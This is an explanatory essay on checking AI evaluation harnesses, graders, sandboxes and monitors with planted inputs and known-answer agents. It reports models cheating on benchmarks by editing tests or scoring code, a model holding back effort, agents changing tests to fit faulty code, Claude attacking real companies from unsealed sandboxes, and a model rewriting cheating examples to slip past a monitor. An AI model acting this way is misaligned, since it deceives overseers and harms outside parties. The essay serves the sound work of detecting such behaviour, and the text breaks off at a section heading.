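A new model's correct score on an evaluation is not known in advance, but it is easy to write an agent whose score is known, such as one that stops immediately and should score 0%, or one that submits the supplied solutions and should score 100%. Running such an agent through a harness tests every step together, from the first prompt to the final percentage, so it can expose faults in how two pieces of code work together even when each passes its own tests. A real model also works if someone else has published its score.

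| Run | Expected score | Faults it exposes | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that does nothing | 0% | Credit for missing work | Correct work marked wrong |
| Agent that submits supplied solutions | 100% | Tasks that cannot be completed, crashes, short time limits | Credit for wrong work; correct answers in another form |
| Model with a published score | The published score, within sampling error | Wrong prompts or settings, replies cut short | Small errors, and errors that cancel |

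In many safety evaluations, an agent that does nothing gets the best possible score. If the harness measures how often a model carries out harmful requests, that agent scores 0%, and so does a real model whose connection to the harness is broken. The more important test run uses a script that returns replies people have already labelled harmful, which should score 100%. If the parser misread 50 of every 80 harmful verdicts, the script would score about 38%.

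### An idle agent that scores 38%

*τ*-bench is a test in which an agent serves simulated customers according to a company's rules. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, reports that an agent returning immediately without doing anything scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks.

The scorer compares the final state of the company's database with the correct state. On some tasks it also looks for required text in the agent's replies. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable, which leaves the database unchanged. Ignoring the customer also leaves the database unchanged, and the task requires no text, so the idle agent passes. An agent that outputs all the data scores slightly higher than the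 idle agent, with 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail.

Repeating the test doesn't lower the idle agent's score. Researchers sometimes measure reliability with pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k attempts. An agent with a 70% chance of solving each task has a pass^4 of 24% (0.7⁴), but the idle agent still scores 38% because it does the same thing every time.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models on 50 airline tasks, and at least seven of them scored below the idle agent's 38%. GPT-5 scored 30%, OpenAI's o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%. A model can only score below 38% by failing some of the tasks that an idle agent passes, perhaps because it changed a booking it should have left alone. A fault in the harness could have the same effect, and the total score doesn't show which was the cause.

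It is better to report two scores, one for the 19 of 50 tasks (38%) that an agent can pass by doing nothing and one for the other 31. Subtracting 38 points from every score would be wrong, because real models don't get those points automatically. The scorer could also require evidence that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer about the decision.

### How closely a published score should match

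Suppose a developer has published a score of 70% for a model, and a researcher runs the same model through a new harness with 200 tasks. The 95% interval is

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200)

or about 63.6% to 76.4%. A score of 66% is consistent with a working harness, while 60% needs an explanation.

This interval treats the published 70% as exact. If the developer got it from a single run on a different set of 200 tasks, both scores contain sampling error and could differ by up to 9 points. If both runs used the same 200 tasks, the scores should be closer, because neither run had an easier set. Say the model always solves 120 of the tasks, never solves 40, and solves each of the other 40 half the time. It still averages 70%, but only the results on the last 40 tasks vary, so two runs should usually score within 4.4 points of each other. Running the model several times on each task shows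 how many tasks it solves only some of the time.

Even a close match is weak evidence against small bugs. A scorer that rejects eight correct answers lowers the score by 4 points, which is well inside the first interval. Narrowing that interval to 2 points either side would take about 2,000 tasks.

Errors can also cancel. If t is the true success rate, m the share of correct work that the scorer rejects and f the share of failed work that it accepts, then

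measured score = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

Suppose the agent's true success rate is t = 70%, and the scorer fails m = 6% of correct work and passes f = 14% of failed work. The measured score is 65.8% + 4.2% = 70%, so the harness reproduces the published result exactly despite making both kinds of error. Scripted agents reveal each error separately. The supplied solutions score 94% instead of 100%, and the idle agent scores 14% instead of 0% if the scorer treats empty work like any other failed work.

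A mismatch can have causes other than a broken harness. The developer may have used a different prompt, allowed more time or tested another version of the model. Models have also occasionally held back effort, as Claude did on some alignment research. None of these explanations applies to the scripted agents, so it makes sense to run them first.

### Finding faulty questions from existing scores

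A harness can work correctly and still mark good answers wrong because the questions or answer keys are faulty. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a benchmark where the correct answer was "$5" and the scorer rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". An agent that submits the supplied solution would pass, so that check misses the fault. To find it, the researcher has to submit the same answer in several forms and check that the score stays the same.

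Checking every question in this way takes a lot of time. Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong at Stanford developed a method that uses models' existing scores to pick out questions that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then explains what may be wrong with each one, and a person makes the final decision. Across nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had demonstrable flaws.

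Correcting a benchmark can greatly change how models rank. DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top after researchers revised one benchmark. Up to 5% of questions or benchmarks have serious flaws, according to Stanford HAI, whose article doesn't make clear which of the two it means.

The 84% is the method's precision, the share of flagged questions that were in fact flawed. It doesn't show how many flawed questions the method missed. If a benchmark had 100 flawed questions and the method flagged 50 questions, 42 of them correctly, its precision would be 84%, but it would have missed 58 flawed questions.

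The method also needs results from many models, which a new safety evaluation rarely has. And it flags questions that stand out from the rest, so it can't detect a harness fault that affects every question equally, such as a time limit that is too short for all of them.

### Agents that get round the scorer

Real agents, unlike scripted ones, sometimes look for loopholes. NIST, the US standards institute, collected several examples in November 2025. METR had seen models raise their scores by changing the tests or scoring code, or by getting hold of an existing answer. Scale AI, another evaluator, found models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

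A harness that such an agent can exploit may pass all three tests. The idle agent scores 0%, the supplied solutions score 100%, and the harness may reproduce a model's published score if that model found the same loophole in the developer's harness.

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that are impossible to solve honestly, so even a capable agent's correct score is known to be zero, and any success must come from cheating. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. These benchmarks show an agent's tendency to cheat when honest work fails, but they are less informative about how often it takes shortcuts on tasks it could have solved.

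For measurement purposes, NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule. A model that finds the answer in a file nobody told it to avoid may have done nothing wrong, but its score no longer measures its ability to solve the problem. Keeping the answers and scoring code outside the agent's environment removes the most obvious ways to cheat. Someone should still read a sample of the successful runs, because a score doesn't show how the agent got it.

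### Eleven months without classifiers

A harness can pass every test before an experiment and break later, or fail on a path the tests didn't cover. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed several faults of this kind in its own systems. It blamed misconfigurations and messy code, and did not attribute the faults to a model.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one fault kept classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons from running on any traffic from the platforms where contractors test models and rate their answers. Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, and the fault lasted until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

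The contractors' traffic carried a flag intended only for internal use. The flag turned off both blocking and logging, so the logs would have shown no harmful requests from contractors whether or not they had sent any. The Next Web does not say how Anthropic eventually noticed the problem.

The team could have exposed the fault on the first day with a planted input, a request that the classifier must block and that sets off an alarm if it gets an answer. At the average rate, finding the fault after a day would have let through about 400,000 exchanges instead of 133 million. The test request has to come from a contractor's account on the contractors' platform. The classifier would have blocked the same request from an ordinary customer's account, so the test would have missed the fault.

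Someone also has to think of testing that route. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk, so a team that relied on it to choose where to send test requests would not have tested those platforms. Comparing totals doesn't require a complete list of routes. If the classifiers examined 133 million fewer requests than the models answered, some traffic is bypassing the classifiers.

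Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review every human message from the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its published assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low" because of the fault.

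A filter for training data failed in a similar way. It was meant to remove a set of transcripts in which models pretend to be aligned, but it was misconfigured and missed them for several generations of models, according to a passage of the August Risk Report quoted by thezvi. A planted document with the marker the filter looks for would have passed through the filter and exposed the mistake. Anthropic also found that some transcripts got through because websites had copied them before the marker was added, and the planted document would not have revealed that.

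### Reasoning that reached the graders

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a grader scores each attempt, called an episode. Anthropic tries to keep the grader from seeing the model's reasoning, because rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach the model to hide what it is considering. The leak that exposed reasoning to the grader in 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was one of a series of such leaks.

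In April 2026, Anthropic reported in a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning in about 8% of its episodes. All of these episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The August Risk Report, as thezvi quotes it, gives 5.1% for Mythos Preview, perhaps because it counts only the exposed episodes that Anthropic then used for training. It also lists leaks in Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which brings the total to at least seven models. Anthropic had believed it had removed almost every source of leakage before it found more.

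Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the leak to several misconfigurations in the code that runs training tasks, but doesn't explain how the leak was first noticed. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month to rebuild the system. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems including broken tasks and rewards a model could earn by cheating. Automated monitors had caught some of the flawed tasks before, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

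Reading what the grader received would have been a simple check. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that inspecting 100 random examples would probably have exposed the 8% leak, provided the inspector knew that reasoning should not be there. If a share p of episodes leaks, the chance of seeing at least one leak in n random episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is above 99.9% for p = 0.08 and n = 100.

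| Share of episodes that leak | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview, April estimate) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | 94% | 110 |
| 1.4% (Opus 4.7) | 76% | 213 |
| 0.2% (Opus 4.6) | 18% | about 1,500 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

The last row matters because Redwood Research describes an earlier, separate leak in Opus 4.6 that affected less than 0.01% of samples, most of them near the end of training. Random sampling would almost certainly have missed it. Taking a few examples of each task type is much more efficient when a leak is confined to certain types, as the 8% leak was.

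Redwood Research also proposes an invariance test, which can run automatically on a large scale. The researcher changes the reasoning, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the reward changes:

R(task, reasoning, answer) = R(task, other reasoning, answer)

If a grader never sees the reasoning, replacing the reasoning must leave the reward unchanged, apart from any randomness in the grader. The replacement has to be different enough to change the reward if the grader does see it. Swapping one confident argument for another might not change it, but replacing the argument with an admission that the answer is a guess probably would.

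Suppose the grader is a language model whose scores for the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and seeing the replacement reasoning lowers the score by 0.02 on average. About 200 pairs from an affected type of task would make the drop twice its standard error. If the researcher mixed all types together and only 8% of episodes leaked, the average drop would be 0.0016, and the same test would need about 31,000 pairs. The researcher therefore needs to analyze each type of task separately.

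In an even more sensitive version, the researcher puts a unique string in the reasoning and searches for it in everything sent to the grader. This finds the leak even if the grader ignores the reasoning, and one episode per task type is enough if that type always leaks.

Redwood Research estimates that noticing the leak in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and building a fairly reliable check a couple of weeks. It acknowledges that it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic. Outsiders can't run the check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They state that they relied solely on the report, so they could assess what Anthropic disclosed about the leaks but not look for others.

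### Sandboxes with an open internet connection

Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations ask Claude to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The evaluations are supposed to run in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the outside world. In some evaluations built by an outside partner, Irregular, the machines had live internet access even though the prompt told Claude they had none, and Claude broke into real organizations' systems.

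Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) clarifies that 141,006 is the number of runs Anthropic reviewed because Claude could have obtained access, not the number that had open access. Six of those runs produced the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July.

The fault lasted at least six months, from the earliest known incident in January 2026 until Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23. That day, Anthropic began a review prompted by OpenAI, whose own models had escaped from a test environment. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Members of the US Congress later wrote, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, that Anthropic had not answered their question about whether anyone had seen unexpected outbound traffic before July 23 or had collected and reviewed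 network logs.

A planted connection attempt would have directly tested whether the sandbox was sealed. Before the evaluation starts, a script inside the sandbox tries to contact a server that the evaluators control. If the server receives anything, the sandbox is open. The script should also run on a machine that is supposed to have internet access, to confirm that it can reach the server. Otherwise a typo in the server's address would make every sandbox look sealed. The script has to try every kind of connection, since a sandbox can block one and leave another open.

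Reading Claude's reasoning would have been a poor substitute. During one run, Mythos 5 recognized that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided the environment was a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

Anthropic's July account lists checking all internet access paths in advance among the measures that would have helped. Since August, Anthropic has asked outside evaluators to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. It also asks them to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and with no internet connection.

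Another of the August rules applies the correct-solution test in a different setting. Evaluators must confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other routes when the intended one is blocked. In two of the July incidents, Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target and then attacked a real company. If the target was unreachable, a script with the correct solution would also have failed, giving evaluators a reason to inspect the setup before any model used it.

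In September, Anthropic reported that its first scan for incidents, which relied on an AI agent's search, had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Staff found these transcripts, which contained the January incident, in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

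Finding the four known incidents again was a known-answer test of the new scan, but four cases are too few to show much. If the scan had only a 47% chance of catching each incident, it would still catch all four about one time in 20. The four may also be unusually easy to find, since earlier searches or staff had already found them. Planting a hundred altered transcripts, with different signs of internet access, would give a much better estimate of the scan's detection rate.

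### Planting failures to test a monitor

Anthropic had already used planted inputs this way to test the monitor that watches its training runs. According to the April risk assessment, staff gave the monitor realistic examples of models cheating for reward. It detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe problems. It was less reliable when a model did only the part of a task that the grader would check, or persuaded the grader with a confident wrong answer.

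The staff then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. When the model had one attempt at each example, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every example still counted as severe. When it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the examples fell below the threshold for severe. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hard, because it does not train models against this monitor. The 90% figure therefore applies to cheating that a model has made little effort to hide.

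The transcripts of the three real incidents in July later provided better test material, and Anthropic ran several monitors on them. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers used in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents. Another group of monitors, which read transcripts afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that its environment was simulated and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

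Researchers can adapt the invariance test for graders to check whether a model's explanations keep a monitor from raising an alarm that the model's actions justify. They remove the explanations from a transcript, leave the actions and their results unchanged, and run the monitor again. If the monitor raises an alarm only on the second run, the explanations had suppressed it.

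## When one model writes both the code and its tests

An agent that writes a scorer will usually write tests for it too, and the tests will usually pass. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 1,000 risky requests a model carried out, but the agent misreads this as the share carried out among requests the model didn't refuse. If the model refused 600 requests and carried out 80, the scorer returns 20% (80 of 400) instead of 8%. The agent bases the test's expected answer on the same misreading, so the test passes.

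Measuring how often this happens requires tasks where both the code and the tests can be checked against a trusted program. Engineering has such tasks, including writing code for the finite element method, which calculates how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces, writing equations for each piece and solving them all together. Finite element programs can have silent bugs too, but exact formulas exist for many simple structures, so these programs are probably easier to test than most safety research code.

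### How FEM-Bench grades a test

*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) gave ten models 33 tasks from a first graduate course in computational mechanics. In one prompt, the model gets a description of a function and writes it. In a separate prompt, it gets the same description, along with the names and short summaries of the tests it should write. It can't run code in either case.

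A function counts as correct if its outputs match those of a reference implementation on a fixed set of inputs. A test succeeds only if it accepts the reference and rejects every faulty program the researchers planted for it. Requiring both rules out tests that accept everything or reject everything.

One of the simplest tasks is to compute a beam's stiffness matrix, a 12 × 12 table that relates the forces on the beam's ends to how the ends move. A beam, like a ruler, may bend more easily in one direction than another, so the function takes two bending constants, Iy and Iz, which one planted error swaps.

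If one end of the beam is fixed and a force F pushes on the other end, theory gives the deflection as

δ = FL³ / (3EI)

where L is the beam's length, E is the stiffness of its material, and I is Iy or Iz, depending on the direction of the force. The benchmark's own test uses F = 100, L = 2, E = 210 million, Iy = 0.04 and Iz = 0.06. For a force in the z direction, the right deflection is about 0.000032. The faulty program gives 0.000021, a third too small, and the test rejects it.

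The faulty program would pass a test that only checks whether the matrix is symmetric, because swapping the constants keeps the matrix symmetric. It would also pass the deflection test if the test's author had chosen a square beam, for which Iy and Iz are equal. Another planted program returns a matrix of random numbers, which fails even the symmetry check. Catching a crude planted error is therefore weak evidence that a test can catch a subtle one.

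### Good coders are not always good testers

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the most correct functions in the first study, 29 of 33 in a single run, and 71.6% of its tests succeeded. GPT-5 got only 22 functions right but had the highest testing score, 73.8%. On the beam task, GPT-5's function was wrong, but both of its tests were good.

The opposite happened on a task that calculates the load at which a frame buckles. When given all the helper functions, nine of the ten models wrote correct code, but none of the ten wrote a successful test. They may all have failed partly because the description of the test was unclear.

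In a November follow-up, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave 15 newer models 17 harder tasks, with five attempts at each. These are six of the models:

| Model | Correct functions | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
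| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 34.7% |

The two columns measure different things, so comparing rankings makes more sense than comparing percentages. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first in coding and eighth in testing. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked eleventh in coding and third in testing.

The hardest function to write was for the Specht element, a type of triangle used to model thin plates. Only four of 75 attempts were correct. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 failed all five of their attempts, yet every test they wrote for the task succeeded. Writing a test can be easier than writing the code because the test only has to check for one property that the faulty programs lack. But as Hamdi and colleagues point out, these scores don't measure whether a model's tests would catch the errors in its own code.

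### Wrong programs that passed their authors' checks

Six of the models also worked as agents that could run their code and revise it before submitting. They submitted 926 programs, and 249 (27%) were wrong. The agents had done some checking on all 249. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the weaknesses in that checking into six types, and one run could have several.

| Weakness | Share of the 249 | Example |
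|---|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% | Tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Tests checked only general properties | 70.3% | Treated a symmetric matrix as confirmation that the formulas were right |
| Code and expected answers shared an error | 28.5% | Misread a material parameter in the same way in both |
| Agent changed the test to fit the output | 12.0% | Replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched the faulty code |
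| Agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | Submitted an untested revision that gave impossible negative values |
| Tolerance was too loose | 4.4% | Allowed an error larger than the correct answer, so zero would pass |

The percentages are rough. Three language models classified the runs and agreed completely on only 104 of them, and a fourth model decided the rest.

Wider testing can fix the most common weakness, as it did for GPU kernels. It doesn't help when the code and the expected answers share an error, because each new expected answer will be wrong in the same way. Such shared errors occurred in 71 runs, about 8% of all submissions.

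Hamdi and colleagues then used different models for coding and testing. GPT-6 Astra wrote the code. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote tests from the task description and ran them on a compiled copy of the program, without seeing the source code or the coder's conversation. The pair got 79 of 85 programs right (92.9%). With the roles reversed, they got 75 right.

Both results are higher than the two models' scores in the table, but those scores come from single responses written without running any code. Hamdi and colleagues also didn't pair either model with a copy of itself. The improvement could come from running the code, from separating the roles, or from using models from two companies.

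The testing model approved all 16 wrong programs. Fifteen were for two tasks that require deriving the Specht element's formulas. Models from different developers can evidently have the same weakness.

### Testing the tests with planted errors

A passing test is informative only if the test would probably have failed on wrong code. Suppose a share w of an agent's programs are wrong, and its tests accept every correct program and a share m of the wrong ones. Among the programs that pass, the share that are wrong is

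P(wrong | pass) = wm / (wm + 1 − w)

In Hamdi and colleagues' experiment, 27% of the programs were wrong (w = 27%). At that rate, if the tests accept 90% of wrong programs (m = 90%), 25% of the programs that pass are wrong, so the tests have hardly helped. If the tests accept only 10% of wrong programs, the figure falls to 3.6%. The researcher can't tell what m is, because the passed tests look the same in both cases.

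A researcher can estimate m by planting errors in copies of the code and counting how many the tests miss. If the tests pass despite a planted error, the researcher should confirm that the change affects some output and then add a test that catches it. The agent that wrote the tests shouldn't choose the errors or see them in advance.

If the tests catch all 20 planted errors, they could still be missing up to about 14% of errors of that kind, because tests with that miss rate would catch all 20 about one time in 20.

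Planted errors also don't reveal a misreading that the code and its tests share. The scorer that returns 20% instead of 8% passes its tests, which may well reject every change to it but would also reject a correct scorer. FEM-Bench avoids this problem because each test must accept a trusted reference. A researcher with no reference can work out a small example by hand and check whether the agent's tests agree with it.

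### What agreement between two programs is worth

The researcher could also have a second agent write the program and compare the results. Suppose each program has a probability p of being wrong, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the programs are always right or wrong together. Then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that both programs are wrong if their errors are independent. The second is the covariance of the errors, which is ρ times the variance p(1 − p). With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0, both programs are wrong 0.25% of the time. With ρ = 0.5, the probability is 0.25% + 2.375%, or about 2.6%, roughly ten times as high.

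Differential testing misses an error only when both programs give the same wrong output. Two programs might each be wrong on 5% of inputs, with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between their errors. If their outputs always match when both are wrong, about 2.8% of the results they agree on are wrong. If their outputs match in only a tenth of those cases, the figure is about 0.3%.

When two scorers label replies as harmful or harmless, any reply they both get wrong receives the same wrong label, so comparing their labels can't reveal the error. Comparing intermediate results, such as the exact text that each scorer's parser extracted, gives the errors more chances to differ.

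The calculation also assumes honest mistakes. A model that wanted to distort a result could make two versions agree on purpose.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers studied this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote of their outputs. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

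In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program.

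Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of the same inputs. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

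Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail with rounding. Near zero, an angle can change by 0.001 radians while its cosine changes by only 0.0000005.

Other programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but these programmers forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' mathematics, not the specification.

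The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. The 1,255 inputs also include some on which the programs failed in different ways, which comparing their outputs would have caught. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

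### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original specification. They had 23 models, running in five agent systems, each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

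Using different programming languages hardly helped. Shape of Code counted the joint failures within each language and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. There were only 429 joint failures overall, so at least 416 inputs must have made two or more programs fail in each language. This fits the conclusion that Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) drew from analysing the original programs, that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared failures.

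Majority voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs, and a group of three programs that voted failed on 131. About 68% of the possible groups never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Where it is ambiguous, a program may count as wrong for following a reasonable reading that differs from the reference implementation's. A researcher who asks two agents for "the harm rate" without defining it runs the same risk.

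### Agents that repeat their mistakes

Running the same agent again is the easiest way to get a second version. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 real bugs from Python projects and let each model try every bug five times. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% passed the project's tests. On 19 of the bugs, all five of its fixes were wrong.

One bug was in Astropy, a library for astronomers. Adding a certain type of array to a table silently converted the array to another type, and the right fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the conversion and added a warning that it would change in future. GPT-5 made the same mistake. A researcher who saw five similar fixes might have taken their agreement as evidence that the fix was right.

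Mehta argues that agents generally keep arriving at the same wrong fix, because wrong fixes for one bug resemble each other far more than fixes for different bugs do (similarity scores of 0.27 and 0.01 for GPT-5). But any two fixes for the same bug are likely to change the same lines. On what appears to be the same measure, GPT-5's fixes had an average similarity of 0.29 across all the bugs, including those it fixed correctly. The scores therefore don't show that its wrong fixes were unusually alike.

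The overlap between models' failures is better evidence. All five of Llama 4's fixes were wrong on 33 bugs and all five of GPT-5's were wrong on 19, with about 17 bugs in common. Chance alone would give an overlap of 12 or 13. For eight of the bugs, no model produced a correct fix in any run.

Having GPT-5 write a failing test before it changed any code didn't help overall. Its success rate went from 44.4% to 44.0%, perhaps because a model that has misunderstood a bug writes a test for the wrong behaviour.

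Models share errors on multiple-choice questions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size. More accurate models also tended to agree more, and if that pattern continues, comparing two models' answers will become a less useful check as models improve.

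A later benchmark found even more agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Correlated errors only partly explain this gap, because weaker models also voted. When nearly every model picks the same "wrong" option, the answer key may contain an error.

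### Why comparing programs can still help

He and colleagues had each model write 18 programs per task, then picked one from the larger group of programs that behaved similarly. This selection improved every model's results, by 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points. GPT-4o mini, for example, went from solving 40.9% of the tasks to 54.4%.

Selection works when correct programs form the larger group, even if the errors in the wrong programs are strongly correlated. But the gains soon level off. GPT-4.1 nano solved 47.4% of the tasks with one program, 51.9% with four, 53.8% with eight and 54.4% with 18.

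A researcher who selects the best available program still needs to know whether it is correct. On 293 of 511 tasks, at least 17 of GPT-4.1 nano's 18 programs were in the same group. The selected program was correct on only about 278 tasks across all 511, so at least about 15 of those near-unanimous choices were wrong.

The source of the test inputs also matters. He et al. generated inputs with an automatic tool. They compared this with a method in which the model writes test cases for its own programs and selects the program with the most agreement. The automatically generated inputs led to better choices of program for six of the seven models.

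### Which kinds of independence help

Changing the programming language or the wording of the prompt does little. He et al. found that rewording the prompt in 18 ways worked slightly less well than sending the same prompt 18 times.

A model from another developer is a better choice for the second version, and it costs little more than running the same model twice. The multiple-choice results suggest that models from different developers share fewer errors. But models from several companies failed on the Specht element, so agreement between two developers' models is only moderate evidence.

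A different algorithm can rule out specific mistakes. The programmers who forgot a case when checking for a straight line were all working with angles. Three points are also in line exactly when the triangle they form has zero area:

(x₂ − x₁)(y₃ − y₁) − (x₃ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁) = 0

A program that uses this formula never calculates an angle, so it can't overlook one of the two cases. For a probe, one program could calculate the area under the ROC curve (a plot of true detections against false alarms), while another calculates how often a true text scores higher than a false one. The two numbers should be equal if ties count as half. The researcher has to specify the second method, because two agents may otherwise both choose the obvious one.

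A specification that a person writes before any code exists helps most with misreadings. The person could define the harm rate as the number of requests carried out divided by all requests, including refused ones, and work out an example by hand. That example would have exposed the error in the scorer that returned 20%. Even a good specification doesn't prevent every shared error. Knight and Leveson carefully revised theirs, and their programmers still made the same mathematical mistakes.

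An analytic answer, such as the formula for the beam's deflection, is the most independent check because it doesn't come from any program. But theory usually gives answers only for simple cases. In one of Hamdi and colleagues' runs, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program to calculate how a rubber-like material deforms. For a uniform deformation, the program's result matched the exact solution to within about 0.00000000001.

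The program still had two bugs. GPT-6 Astra found the first by trying other loads and shapes. It found the second by shifting the object's whole boundary, which should move every interior point by the same amount, but one point ended up in the wrong place.

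## Automated reviewers tested on planted errors

A researcher can also ask a model to read finished code, or the paper that reports its results, and list the mistakes. The review takes minutes and the list usually looks thorough, but it doesn't show what the reviewer missed or how many of the complaints are wrong. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewer finds helps estimate how much it misses. One of the most thorough tests of this kind comes from economics.

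### Errors planted in economics papers

Between January and April 2026, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI systems write 1,000 papers, each estimating the effect of a policy such as a tax or subsidy. Paying experts to read them all would have cost too much. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested whether language models could check the papers.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott began with a taxonomy, the CRED codebook (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which defines the types of error that count. They expect to keep revising the codebook, now at version 0.92, and don't claim that it covers every error. The CRED benchmark uses policy evaluation papers with planted errors, and its main score is recall, the share of planted errors that a reviewer reports. A high score therefore shows only that a reviewer is good at finding the types of error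 the codebook defines.

One of their examples is a paper that claims to have downloaded US Census Bureau data, run a particular kind of regression, and found that a policy raised an outcome by 15 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.02. A good reviewer should check each of these claims. The reviewer can catch some errors from the text alone. A p-value of 0.02 normally means that the estimate is about 2.33 times its standard error, so the standard error should be about 6.4 points. If the paper's table gives 3 points, one of the numbers is wrong. But the reviewer needs the code to confirm that the authors ran the regression they describe.

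### From 30% recall to 99%

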